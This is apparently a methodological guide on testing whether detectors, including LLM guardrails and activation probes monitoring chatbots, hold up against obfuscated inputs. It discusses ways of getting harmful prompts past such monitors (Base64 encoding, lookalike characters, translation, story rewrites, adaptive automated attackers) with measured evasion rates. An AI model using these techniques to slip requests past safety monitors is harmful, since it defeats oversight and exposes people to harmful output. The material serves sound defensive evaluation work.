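# How to test whether detectors generalise to obfuscated examples

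## Detectors, obfuscation and the limits of a clean test

A detector is a classifier that labels an input as belonging to an unwanted class (positive) or not (benign). Mail providers use detectors against spam, antivirus companies against malware, and online platforms against prohibited images. Chatbot companies use detectors called guardrails to stop harmful requests before they reach the language model. People whose content a detector would block often respond with obfuscation, which means changing the form of an input to hide it from the detector while keeping the content they need. For instance, a spammer misspells a word, or a malware author compresses a program so that its instructions are unreadable until it runs.

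Developers usually test a detector on a clean split, a set of unmanipulated examples from the same sources as the training data. A high score on this split doesn't show that the detector works on obfuscated inputs. To test that, evaluators build an adversarial split, a fixed set of manipulated examples that they use only for testing.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each input a score, which should be higher for positive inputs than for benign ones. Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores at or above it. The table shows the scores of an invented detector on 100 positive and 900 benign examples.

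| Score | Positive examples | Benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 60 | 9 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.5 | 15 | 135 |
| under 0.2 | 5 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 80 of the 100 positive examples, a recall of 80%. Guardrail papers often give the false negative rate instead, which here is 20%. The detector also flags 45 of the 900 benign examples, a false positive rate of 5%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are positive, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 0.71. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 93.5%, only 3.5 percentage points higher than a detector that never flagged anything would score on the same data.

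Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers recall to 60% and the false positive rate to 1%, and raises precision to 87%, but F1 is still 0.71. A threshold, together with the recall and false positive rate it gives, is called an operating point, and these two operating points can't be told apart by F1. AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against false positive rate as the threshold moves, and it equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one. Perfect separation gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. The table gives about 0.94, if two examples in the same row count as a tie worth half. A high AUC means that some good threshold exists, but the detector may still perform poorly if the operator has set a different one.

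The choice of threshold can greatly change a detector's measured recall. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a guardrail for language models, also called Reflex-Guard, on 60 prompts from one type of attack. Recall was 0% at the default threshold of 0.25 and 100% at 0.03, because the prompts had an average score of only 0.05. The 100% is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at 0.03, since a threshold that low may also flag many harmless prompts.

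Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how many benign examples the test set holds. If the invented detector were tested on 9,000 benign examples instead of 900, with the same error rates, its precision would fall from 64% to 15%. A test set with few positives causes a related problem. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, scored their guardrail with two evaluation programs on 945 chatbot replies, of which only 6.5% were harmful. The second program recorded fifteen more false positives and one more miss, which lowered precision from 0.689 to 0.568.

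### Obfuscation in four domains

Obfuscation methods differ in what they change about a text. Encoding replaces the whole string. Base64, the usual example, rewrites it in a 64-character alphabet, which any computer can reverse. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, explain that encoding can get past a language model's safety training because that training covers few such inputs, while the model's much broader earlier training still lets it read them. A guardrail may therefore be unable to decode a string that the model it protects can read. Character substitution keeps the words but swaps letters for lookalikes from another alphabet, or inserts invisible spaces. Paraphrase keeps ordinary spelling but changes the wording, and translation changes the language.

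The same manipulation can affect detectors very differently. In *RAID* (2024), Dugan, Hwang and colleagues applied 11 manipulations to machine-written text and tested 12 detectors, with each threshold tuned to a false positive rate of 5% on human writing. Replacing letters with lookalikes cut the recall of the commercial detector Originality from 85.0% to 9.3%, but that of its competitor GPTZero only from 66.5% to 66.2%. Swapping words for synonyms lowered the recall of the detector Binoculars from 79.6% to 43.5%, but raised that of an older detector, built to recognise the output of the language model GPT-2, from 56.7% to 79.4%. The researchers suspect that the model which chose the synonyms had training data similar to the older detector's, so the swaps made the text more like what that detector was trained on.

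Translation has similarly uneven effects. Oblakov and colleagues tested guardrails on 4,417 prompt injections (attempts to override a model's instructions) in English and Russian. Llama-Guard-4-12B caught 66% of the English prompts and 53% of the Russian ones, while Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety's detection rate rose from 83% to 93%. Neither set has any benign prompts, so the rise could mean that Nemotron flags more Russian text of every kind.

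Renaming variables in source code, or inserting statements that never execute, does not change how the program behaves. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, used 11 changes of this sort to test detectors of security flaws. Such changes are useful even when nobody is trying to hide a flaw, because a detector that responds to the flaw itself should give the same result before and after them.

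Malware authors pack finished programs by compressing or encrypting the file and attaching a routine that restores the original code when the program runs. A static detector, which inspects files without running them, then finds little of the original code, although *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) notes that areas such as the file header stay readable. Packing also has legitimate uses, such as speeding up downloads and protecting intellectual property. Among the 200,000 Windows programs in *ViPER* (2026), packed files made up 76.20% of the malware and 73.08% of the benign software.

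In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) built 22 image obfuscations similar to ones they had observed in attempts to get past Google's image policy classifiers. Some lay icons or patterns over the picture, while others shift its colours, distort its perspective or blend it into another photograph. The tampering is obvious, but a viewer can still tell what the image shows. Real attackers may use even simpler methods. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

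### Why a clean split says little about this

A clean split usually divides one dataset at random, so the test part has the same regularities as the training part. Some of these regularities are shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in one dataset but aren't what makes an example positive. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment that trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had used location and ignored shape. More testing on pictures with the original layout would never have exposed this, because location and shape predict the same labels in those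 pictures.

The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It identified the hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the X-ray, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction.

Detectors of unwanted content can also score well by relying on features unrelated to what they are meant to detect. Risse and Böhme assembled 26,200 C functions, half of them vulnerable and half the patched versions of the same functions. Vulnerability detectors reach up to 70% accuracy on the usual benchmarks, but six leading ones, trained on ordinary data, did worse on average than random guessing at distinguishing vulnerable functions from their patched versions. Because a patch may leave most of a function unchanged, this is strong evidence that the benchmark scores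 came from features unrelated to the vulnerability. Similarly, Le and colleagues point out that prompt detectors can do well on some datasets largely by flagging words like "ignore".

Obfuscation tends to destroy the shortcut features that detectors rely on while leaving the harmful content in place. Encoding a prompt removes telltale words, and packing a file hides familiar byte patterns. But some shortcuts survive. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) trained a malware classifier on data in which every file, malicious or benign, was packed. The classifier still separated the classes largely by traces of digital certificates, which the benign files had and the malicious ones lacked. Obfuscation can also become a shortcut itself. If most packed files in the training data are malicious, a detector may learn to flag packing, which would make its recall on packed malware misleadingly high.

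Clean accuracy still has some value. In tests by Stimberg and colleagues, the pretrained model that did best on ordinary photographs also did best on the three obfuscations held out for testing. But the ranking does not always carry over. Of the 12 detectors in *RAID*, Originality had the highest recall on unmanipulated text, but it came last among the six whose results on lookalike letters Dugan and colleagues compared.

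### Natural shift, fixed split, adaptive attack

Papers report "robustness" based on three quite different tests. Suppose a guardrail was trained on last year's prompts. To test natural distribution shift, an evaluator could try it on this year's prompts from a different chatbot. For a fixed adversarial split, she could apply ten manipulations, chosen in advance, to harmful prompts and count how many the guardrail catches. In an adaptive attack, she would study the guardrail, send it prompts, watch what gets through and revise her attack until it works.

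Under natural shift, the examples come from a different source but have not been altered. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 image classifiers across 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. The pattern may be weaker outside image models from 2020, but it is reason enough not to cite a good score on an adversarial split as evidence about next year's ordinary traffic. A few test sets are borderline. ImageNet-A, which Taori and colleagues count as natural, consists of unmodified photographs that its makers selected because one network had misclassified them.

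An evaluator who uses a fixed adversarial split chooses the manipulations before seeing how the detector responds. Dugan and colleagues assumed an attacker with a single try and no knowledge of the detector, and Stimberg and colleagues left out any manipulation that needed access to the model's predictions. Detectors can then be compared because they are all tested on the same examples, and others can repeat the test. The result applies only to those manipulations and perhaps to similar ones.

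*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defenders have fully specified their method, by an adversary who exploits knowledge of that method. Only the threat model restricts this adversary, meaning the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explain that off-the-shelf attacks are no substitute because their inventors tuned them against earlier defences, so the attacks may fail against a new one for accidental reasons. They call a defence's success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". They also note that if a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, whereas an adversary deliberately searches for one. In *Defending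 against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that had stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones.

That paper calls a benchmark "static" when its attack strings are fixed in advance, but *Yuvion LLM* (2026), on content moderation, uses "static" for sets of standard expressions of prohibited content and "dynamic" for sets with more paraphrase, camouflage and euphemism. Readers can't tell from either label whether anyone developed the examples against the detector under test.

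### From spam filters to guardrails

This contest is older than deep learning. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word, without making the email much harder to read. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spammers began putting their text inside images around 2005. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added noise to the images, much like the noise in CAPTCHAs.

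An early case from malware research shows that a failed attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious examples. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinear design. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack was in effect suited to linear classifiers. Biggio's group designed an attack for nonlinear classifiers that followed the direction in which the detector's score changed fastest, and it succeeded. Šrndić and Laskov later used that method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

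At about the same time, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make deep networks misclassify photographs. Researchers proposed many defences over the next few years, and others quickly broke most of them, which prompted the guidance from Carlini and colleagues. Content moderation has a different problem, because someone posting a banned picture does not mind if the tampering shows. Stimberg and colleagues found that training a network to resist the invisible changes made it perform worse on their visible obfuscations.

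In 2026, Oblakov and colleagues tested 35 language-model guardrails on one suite that included Russian requests in both clean and obfuscated form. Obfuscation raised the share of harmful requests missed from 10% to 21% for YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, which had the best overall score, and from 12% to 24% for the runner-up, SingGuard-2B. The researchers fixed all eight obfuscations in advance and state that they did not test adaptive attacks, so a determined attacker might do considerably better than these figures suggest.

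## Deciding what the split is meant to show

The same adversarial split can be stronger evidence of generalisation for one detector than for another, depending on their training data. Suppose two guardrails each catch 95% of a set of harmful prompts encoded in Base64. The first was trained on thousands of other Base64 prompts, so its score shows only that it can handle new requests in a familiar format. The second was trained without any encoded text, so its score is evidence that it can cope with an unfamiliar obfuscation.

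Evaluators should write down the claim first and then choose data that could prove it wrong. If they build the split first, they may be tempted to word the claim to fit what the split contains. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise starts its five-step process for evaluating safeguards by asking developers to state what the safeguards must achieve. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness with no stated attacker is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

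Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) explain in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades language model researchers commonly required only that the test data differ from the training data, and usually ensured this by splitting one dataset at random. After reviewing 449 papers, they proposed that researchers fill in an "evaluation card". The card records, among other things, what kind of difference separates the training and test data and whether that difference arose naturally or was generated, as it nearly always is in an adversarial split.

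### A ladder of novelty

The table lists six kinds of test, roughly from least to most demanding. The example is a guardrail trained on plain prompts and prompts in Base64.

| What is new | What to hold out | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The test prompts, in every version | "It catches new harmful prompts in Base64." |
| Template or parameters | Also the wrapper texts or settings used in the test | "It still works when the attacker rewords the instructions around the Base64 string." |
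| Obfuscation in a known family | Also every example of that obfuscation, such as Base32 | "It catches prompts in Base32, an encoding it never trained on." |
| Obfuscation family | Also every obfuscation in that family | "It catches prompts with swapped characters, though it trained only on encodings." |
| Source | Everything from that source, including copies in other datasets | "It works on prompts that other people collected elsewhere." |
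| Attacker's response | Nothing in advance, but the detector must stay frozen during the attack | "This attacker, with this budget, got through this often." |

All of these tests need new items, because a detector may recognise a prompt with lookalike letters if the same prompt appeared in training with ordinary spelling. The order is only rough, because new templates and obfuscations change the form of a prompt, whereas a new source mostly changes its content. A detector can handle one kind of change and fail on the other, so an evaluator who changes both at once won't know which caused a low score.

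The boundaries between families of obfuscation are a matter of judgement. ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, could count as an encoding or as a character substitution. For a guardrail trained on encodings, a result on ROT13 is evidence about a new family only if ROT13 is classed as a character substitution. Evaluators should decide how to group the obfuscations before they see any scores.

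Datasets with different names can share a source. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a held-out test of 200 prompts from a collection called In the Wild Jailbreak Prompts. The training set had a different name, but its makers report drawing its jailbreak prompts from the same collection. The test therefore shows at most that the detector handles new items. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) divides its data by what the attacker is trying to obtain, and tests a jailbreak detector on goals missing from the data used to calibrate it. This does test new content, but it provides little evidence about new ways of hiding that content.

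*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between a new source and a responding attacker. The researchers built a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). Their probe monitors Beam, a model from Reflection AI, for signs that a user wants help with a cyberattack. They set the threshold on their own validation data and kept it for outside test sets. One test on a new source used single requests from an outside benchmark. The probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.73% of the benign ones, with standard errors of 1.3 and 0.85 percentage points.

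Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks by Shade, an automated attacker that adapts to its target. The share of all Shade's attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the researchers point out that Shade had adapted to Beam and never received feedback from the probe, so the figure doesn't show how well the probe would do against an attacker that adapts to it.

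### What the threat model has to state

A threat model for an obfuscation test should say what the attacker knows, what the manipulated content must still achieve, who or what will read it, and what resources each attempt takes. Without these details, readers can't compare results. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems such as robots, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models, and the same applies to recall on an adversarial split. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that Arp and colleagues found ten recurring pitfalls in machine learning for computer security, including inappropriate threat models.

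*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes an attacker's knowledge as ranging from "white-box" (full access to the model and its defences) to "no-box" (no knowledge and no direct access). *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) notes that research often treats an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as simply present or absent. Many real attackers are somewhere in between. For example, a spammer with his own mail account can see which messages arrive but knows nothing about the filter's design. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Defenders may keep a small secret, such as a key, if they can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

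The manipulated content must also still work as intended. Carlini and colleagues observe that a malware author can change a program freely as long as it keeps its malicious behaviour. This requirement is harder to check for prompts, because rewriting a harmful request may make it harmless. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) counted a rewritten prompt as a successful attack only if it got past the monitor and the chatbot's answer was at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

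An attacker can obfuscate a text only as far as its intended reader can still understand it. For a spam email that reader is a person, but a Base64 prompt only has to make sense to the chatbot. If the chatbot can't decode the string, letting it through does no harm, but a more capable chatbot might decode the same string next year. The threat model should therefore name the chatbot and its version.

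The penalty for a failed attempt matters because attackers can try again. Kramár and colleagues tested an automated attacker on 100 harmful requests, with 20 runs for each. It had up to ten turns per run and learned after each turn whether it had succeeded. This worked no better than repeating the first turn independently. After they improved the attacker's instructions, a single turn succeeded 26% of the time. If every request had that same chance on every try, ten independent tries would succeed about 95% of the time (1 − 0.74¹⁰). Real requests vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, recall measured on single attempts is a poor guide to how well a detector will stop an attacker who can retry without penalty, though it is more informative if the provider bans accounts after one flagged prompt.

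### How Google DeepMind divided its data

The study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind is a useful model because it states which kinds of data they used for training, which for setting the threshold and which only for testing. They wanted probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the study's design and the error rates of the probe they selected for further experiments.

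| Data | In training? | Used to set threshold? | Test error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts (false positive rate)** | | | | |
| Short everyday prompts | Yes | Yes | 0.7% | – |
| Short security questions | Yes | No | 6.71% | 3.7–11.9% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | Yes | No | 11.48% | 5.7–21.8% |
| Very long coding prompts | No | No | 1.23% | 0.7–2.3% |
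| **Attacks (false negative rate)** | | | | |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | 8.58% | 6.3–11.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | 26.25% | 21.3–31.9% |
| Very long attacks | No | No | 3.03% | 1.5–6.1% |
| Existing jailbreaks | No | No | 2.41% | – |
| Automated red teaming | No | No | 42.46% | 37.9–47.2% |

The paper gives no error bars for these separate rates, but most of its percentages fit whole-number counts, such as 7 misses in 231 very long attacks. The last column uses those counts to give Wilson intervals, a standard estimate of the uncertainty in a proportion. The intervals are approximate because the paper lists larger sample sizes for several rows, and they reflect only the size of the test. The rate for everyday prompts is rounded too coarsely to recover a count. The jailbreak set repeats the same harmful requests with different known jailbreaks, so an interval that treated its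 prompts as independent would be too narrow.

The long-context results support the clearest claim. The researchers buried short requests in code from public repositories, producing prompts of up to about a million tokens (word fragments). They also removed 1,711 of 2,147 candidate attacks because the underlying requests matched the short training data. A standard attention probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 9.98% of short attacks but 87.88% of very long ones. The selected probe, also trained without long prompts, missed only 3.03% of the long attacks. The false positive rate is also essential, because another design missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts.

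The researchers set the threshold by minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on an everyday prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack. None of the everyday prompts used for this involved coding, whereas all of those in the test did. This is stricter than setting the threshold on a random sample of the test distribution, and closer to real use, where an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic it will apply to.

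Existing jailbreaks and automated red teaming were both new to the probe, but it missed 2.41% of the jailbreaks and 42.46% of the red-teaming examples. A single average for "unseen attacks" would depend mainly on how many of each the test contained. In the red-teaming set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each request as a story. It had one attempt at each request and no feedback, so the set tests a new obfuscation rather than an attacker who responds to the probe, although the paper also calls the set "adaptive". Neither set has benign counterparts, so the low miss rate on jailbreaks could partly reflect a tendency to flag anything that looks like a jailbreak.

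"Test-only" also needs some qualification. The researchers compared test errors before settling on the selected probe, so the test data influenced the choice of design somewhat. The automated search that produced two of the competing probes also used some long-context data to judge its candidates. The researchers don't think this distorted the results much, and they retrained those probes before the final comparison. The study shows that the better designs beat the simple baselines, but not which of them is best, because the 95% intervals for the overall weighted error are wide and mostly overlap.

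### New content or new surface forms

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested jailbreak detectors on three splits of one corpus of nine public sources. The random split mixes all nine and divides them into training, validation and test parts. In the source split, the detectors were trained on four sources and tested on the other five. For the obfuscated split, the researchers altered the items of the random split by replacing some letters with digits or symbols, garbling some words and inserting invisible characters.

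LightGBM, a classifier that needs little compute and relies on the frequencies of words and short character sequences, caught 95.9% of jailbreaks in the random split, 94.2% in the obfuscated split and only 26.0% in the source split. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, caught 97.1%, 55.7% and 66.5% respectively. LightGBM therefore did better than Gemma-2-2B against altered spelling but much worse on new sources.

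The obfuscated split tests new surface forms but not new content, because its prompts come from the same sources as the training data, with the same jailbreak templates and similar requests. A detector that has memorised popular templates can do well if enough of their wording survives. Much of it does here, because only the letters a, e, o and s could turn into digits or symbols, each with a probability of 30%, and the garbling affected about 15% of words. The source split has the opposite limitation, since its prompts are new but not obfuscated. To test both together, the researchers would have had to obfuscate the prompts from the five held-out sources. Repeating the source split with each source left out in turn (leave-one-dataset-out testing) would show how much the result depends on these particular five.

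Even the claim about surface forms depends on what the detectors were trained on. Majhi and colleagues say that the obfuscation test uses detectors trained on clean prompts, and report an F1 of 0.948 for LightGBM. But they also list 27,641 obfuscated training examples and a LightGBM threshold tuned for that split, and in an appendix LightGBM alone scores only 0.35 on it. The most likely explanation is that the higher score belongs to a version trained on obfuscated prompts. If so, it shows only that LightGBM can handle new items under an obfuscation it was trained on, and 0.35 is the better guide to its performance on an unfamiliar one.

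The source split, which holds out five of the nine sources for testing, is an even clearer example. Gemma-2-2B has an F1 of 0.795 when trained on the other four sources, and 0.997 on the same test set when trained on the random split. The random split's training set draws on all nine sources, so it includes prompts from the five "held-out" ones and probably many of the test prompts themselves. F1 is also a poor measure for this test set, which has 3,196 jailbreaks and only 100 benign prompts, because a detector that flagged everything would score 0.985.

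### A worked claim sheet

A claim sheet records these decisions before anyone runs the test. The one below is for an imaginary prompt detector trained on plain prompts and prompts encoded in Base64 or hexadecimal.

| Entry | Decision |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector catches at least 80% of harmful English requests in Base32, and flags at most 5% of harmless requests in Base32. |
| Novelty | A new obfuscation in a known family |
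| Attacker | Knows that a detector exists but can't see its scores, and has one attempt per request |
| What a prompt must achieve | With the detector switched off, the named version of the chatbot decodes the prompt and gives a harmful answer. |
| Held out | All Base32 text, and all 400 harmful and 400 harmless test requests in any form, from training, tuning and threshold setting |
| Benign set | The 400 harmless requests in Base32, on similar subjects to the harmful ones, plus 2,000 ordinary plain prompts |
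| Operating point | The threshold that flags 1% of plain benign validation prompts, fixed before the test. The results will include the false positive rate on the 2,000 plain test prompts. |
| Result that would refute the claim | The detector flags 304 or fewer of the 400 harmful requests, or 29 or more of the 400 harmless ones. |
| Result that would support it | The detector flags 336 or more of the harmful requests and 11 or fewer of the harmless ones. |

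The cut-offs come from 95% Wilson intervals. If the detector flags 304 of the 400 harmful requests, the interval ends at 79.9%, below the claimed 80%. If it flags 336, the interval starts at 80.1%. A result in between leaves the claim undecided, and a larger test set would narrow that range. A poor score on lookalike letters would not refute the claim, which covers only Base32. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to published attacks. An attack outside the stated threat model may show that a defence has limited practical use, but it does not refute the defence's claim.

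## Making obfuscated examples and checking their labels

The Base32 prompts in the claim sheet are easy to make, because short programs can encode any text and decode the result. Most obfuscations are harder to get right. A paraphrase may drop the harmful part of a request, and a picture under a heavy pattern may no longer show anything recognisable. Evaluators need manipulations strong enough to test the detector, and they have to check that each manipulated example still belongs to its original class.

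### Where the manipulations come from

Evaluators can collect obfuscated examples that people have used, write scripts that obfuscate ordinary examples, ask people to write new ones, or have a language model rewrite existing ones. The ratings in the table are rough, since a carefully written script can produce more realistic examples than a careless human writer.

| Source | Realism | Coverage | Cost | Repeatability |
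|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in use | High | Only past attempts that somebody noticed | High, because people must find and label them | Low, because nobody can produce more on demand |
| Scripts | Depends on how well the author knows real attempts | Only what somebody thought to program | Low | High, given the same code, settings and random seed |
| People | High if they know what attackers know | Inventive, but few examples | High | Low |
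| Language model | Fluent, but perhaps unlike real attackers' wording | Broad, but skewed towards the model's habits | Low, apart from checking the labels | Lasts as long as that version of the model is available |

Collections of real attempts can miss the failures that evaluators most want to know about. In the phishing study that NIST describes, researchers searched 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, so they couldn't have found pages that it had confidently let through. One compromise is to study real attempts and write scripts that imitate them, as Stimberg and colleagues did for images.

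Some scripts apply a fixed rule, such as changing American spellings to British ones. Others search for a change that fools a particular model. TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers, ranks the words in a text by how much they affect the classifier's output and replaces them with synonyms until the output changes. Searching can take many queries to the classifier. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared TextFooler's search with a genetic algorithm from another attack, GeneticAttack. On film reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's search 91.1%, but the genetic algorithm needed about 3,226 queries per review, compared with 77 for TextFooler's.

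Human writers can come up with things that no script contains. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) combines scripted and human-written examples to test language-understanding models on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. DeBERTa, the model with the best average, got 74.9% of the examples with typos right but only 22.8% of those from ANLI, a collection that people wrote to fool language models. ANLI's questions may simply be harder, though, because they were written from scratch rather than altered from easier ones. Wang and colleagues also point out that paid writers tend to make minimal effort and reuse the same tricks, so their examples cover a narrower range.

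A language model can rewrite thousands of prompts in an afternoon, but a commercial model may be withdrawn within a year. Dugan and colleagues used an OpenAI model in November 2023 to generate some of the text in *RAID*, their benchmark for detectors of machine-written text. OpenAI had withdrawn the model by early January, so the researchers could no longer use it to extend the benchmark to new subjects. Evaluators should therefore save the rewritten examples, along with the prompt and the model version.

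### Strength, variety and numbers

Manipulations vary in strength, for example in the share of words they change or how opaque an overlay is. The test is hardly different from the clean split if the manipulation is too weak, and the content disappears if it is too strong. Wang and colleagues discarded word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed. For most of their attacks, Dugan and colleagues made only a small percentage of the possible changes, to keep the result inconspicuous. But they replaced every letter that had a suitable lookalike, since an untrained reader can't see the difference.

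Limits like these suit an attacker who has to avoid notice, but not one who sends Base64-encoded text to a chatbot. If the threat model doesn't specify how strong the obfuscation is, evaluators can test three or four strengths and report recall at each, which also shows whether recall falls gradually or suddenly as the obfuscation gets stronger.

If an overlay always has the same colour and spacing, a detector may learn that pattern without learning anything about overlays in general. Random parameters make it harder for a detector to do well this way. The scripts of Stimberg and colleagues draw values such as line width and rotation angle at random for each image. These values are worth saving so that someone can later check whether the detector's misses cluster at one end of the range.

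Attackers can also combine obfuscations. Twenty-two obfuscations give 231 pairs, ignoring order, so an evaluator will usually have to test a sample. Order can matter a great deal. A reader can recover the whole message if a script swaps letters for lookalikes and then encodes the text in Base64, but if the script encodes first, the swaps will usually stop the string from decoding.

Evaluators who can check only a fixed number of examples must choose between testing many obfuscations and testing many examples of each. Suppose they can check 1,000 examples. If all 1,000 use one obfuscation and the detector flags 80%, the 95% Wilson interval for recall runs from 77% to 82%. If they use 20 obfuscations with 50 examples each, a recall of 80% on one of them has an interval from 67% to 89%. The 20 obfuscations are still usually the better choice for a claim about unfamiliar obfuscations, because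 recall can vary widely between obfuscations and evaluators can't measure that variation by testing only one.

### An image benchmark, step by step

Stimberg and colleagues, for example, built their benchmark from ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 207 of the classes and merged them into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and clock, because even a person would struggle to tell more than a hundred dog breeds apart under a heavy overlay. They also cropped and resized every photograph to the same dimensions, because the effect of some obfuscations depends on image size.

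They then wrote 22 obfuscations, 19 for training and 3 held out for testing. When an obfuscation added a second picture, they made sure that picture contained nothing from the 16 classes, because a photograph of a dog blended with one of a boat would have two correct labels.

To set the strength of each obfuscation, they tried a grid of settings and picked the one at which a reference model, a large Big Transfer image classifier, performed worst. They then looked at 50 images obfuscated at that setting. If more than 2 were unrecognisable, they moved to settings that were easier for the model until no more than 2 were. Finally, they defined a range around the chosen setting, and the script draws a random value from that range for each image.

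The benchmark holds out three obfuscations. ColorPatternOverlay turns the picture grey and lays a coloured pattern over it. LowContrastTriangles lowers the contrast by different amounts in three areas. PerspectiveComposition places the picture inside another photograph, for instance on a phone screen. The researchers picked these three because they cover several kinds of manipulation, combine ideas from the training obfuscations and were among the hardest for several types of model. PerspectiveComposition, for example, merges a training obfuscation that distorts perspective with one that pastes the image into a photograph. Because of this overlap, the benchmark tests whether detectors generalise to new obfuscations, but hardly tests whether they generalise to new families of obfuscation.

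A model gets credit for a photograph only if it classifies all three held-out versions correctly, to simulate an uploader who tries several tricks. The score also weights the 16 classes equally. Otherwise, a classifier that recognised every dog and nothing else would score almost 53%.

The table gives results for four models. ResNet-50 is a standard, fairly small image classifier. ViT-B8, a vision transformer, is the best of the 38 pretrained models in the study.

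| Model | Obfuscations in training | Clean images | Range over the 19 training obfuscations | ColorPattern-Overlay | LowContrast-Triangles | Perspective-Composition | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 96.1% | 19.1–65.6% | 34.9% | 15.2% | 34.8% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-50 | All 19 | 95.3% | 80.6–93.7% | 36.1% | 22.1% | 34.7% | 5.4% |
| Big Transfer | None | 97.8% | 54.7–89.8% | 64.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 22.7% |
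| ViT-B8 | None | 99.1% | 81.2–97.3% | 86.6% | 89.3% | 71.5% | 61.9% |

Training on the 19 obfuscations made ResNet-50 very good at those 19 but barely helped with the other three. Its score on those three rose from 4.9% to 5.4%, which is less than the standard deviation between training runs (1.1 points). The comparison is not quite exact, because the first ResNet-50 was an existing public model whose makers had prepared its training images differently. But larger ResNets trained on all 19 scored at most 6.6%, while ViT-B8 reached 61.9% without training on any of the obfuscations. The result may not hold for every type of model, since a vision transformer that Stimberg and colleagues trained on the 19 improved noticeably on ColorPatternOverlay and LowContrastTriangles, though not on PerspectiveComposition.

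The label check is the weakest step. Two of the 50 inspected images were unrecognisable, which is 4%, but with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The researchers also inspected images at only one setting but allowed a range around it in the benchmark, so some benchmark images may be harder to recognise than those they inspected. The all-three rule adds to the problem, because if 4% of each held-out set is unrecognisable, up to 12% of the photographs could have at least one version that nobody could classify. That would matter for a model scoring close to 90%, though it hardly matters for one that scores 5%.

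Stimberg and colleagues published the obfuscated images but withheld the code that made them, because it might help people evade real filters. Others can therefore repeat the test exactly, but they would have to write their own code to apply the same obfuscations to other images.

### The effect of tuning against one model

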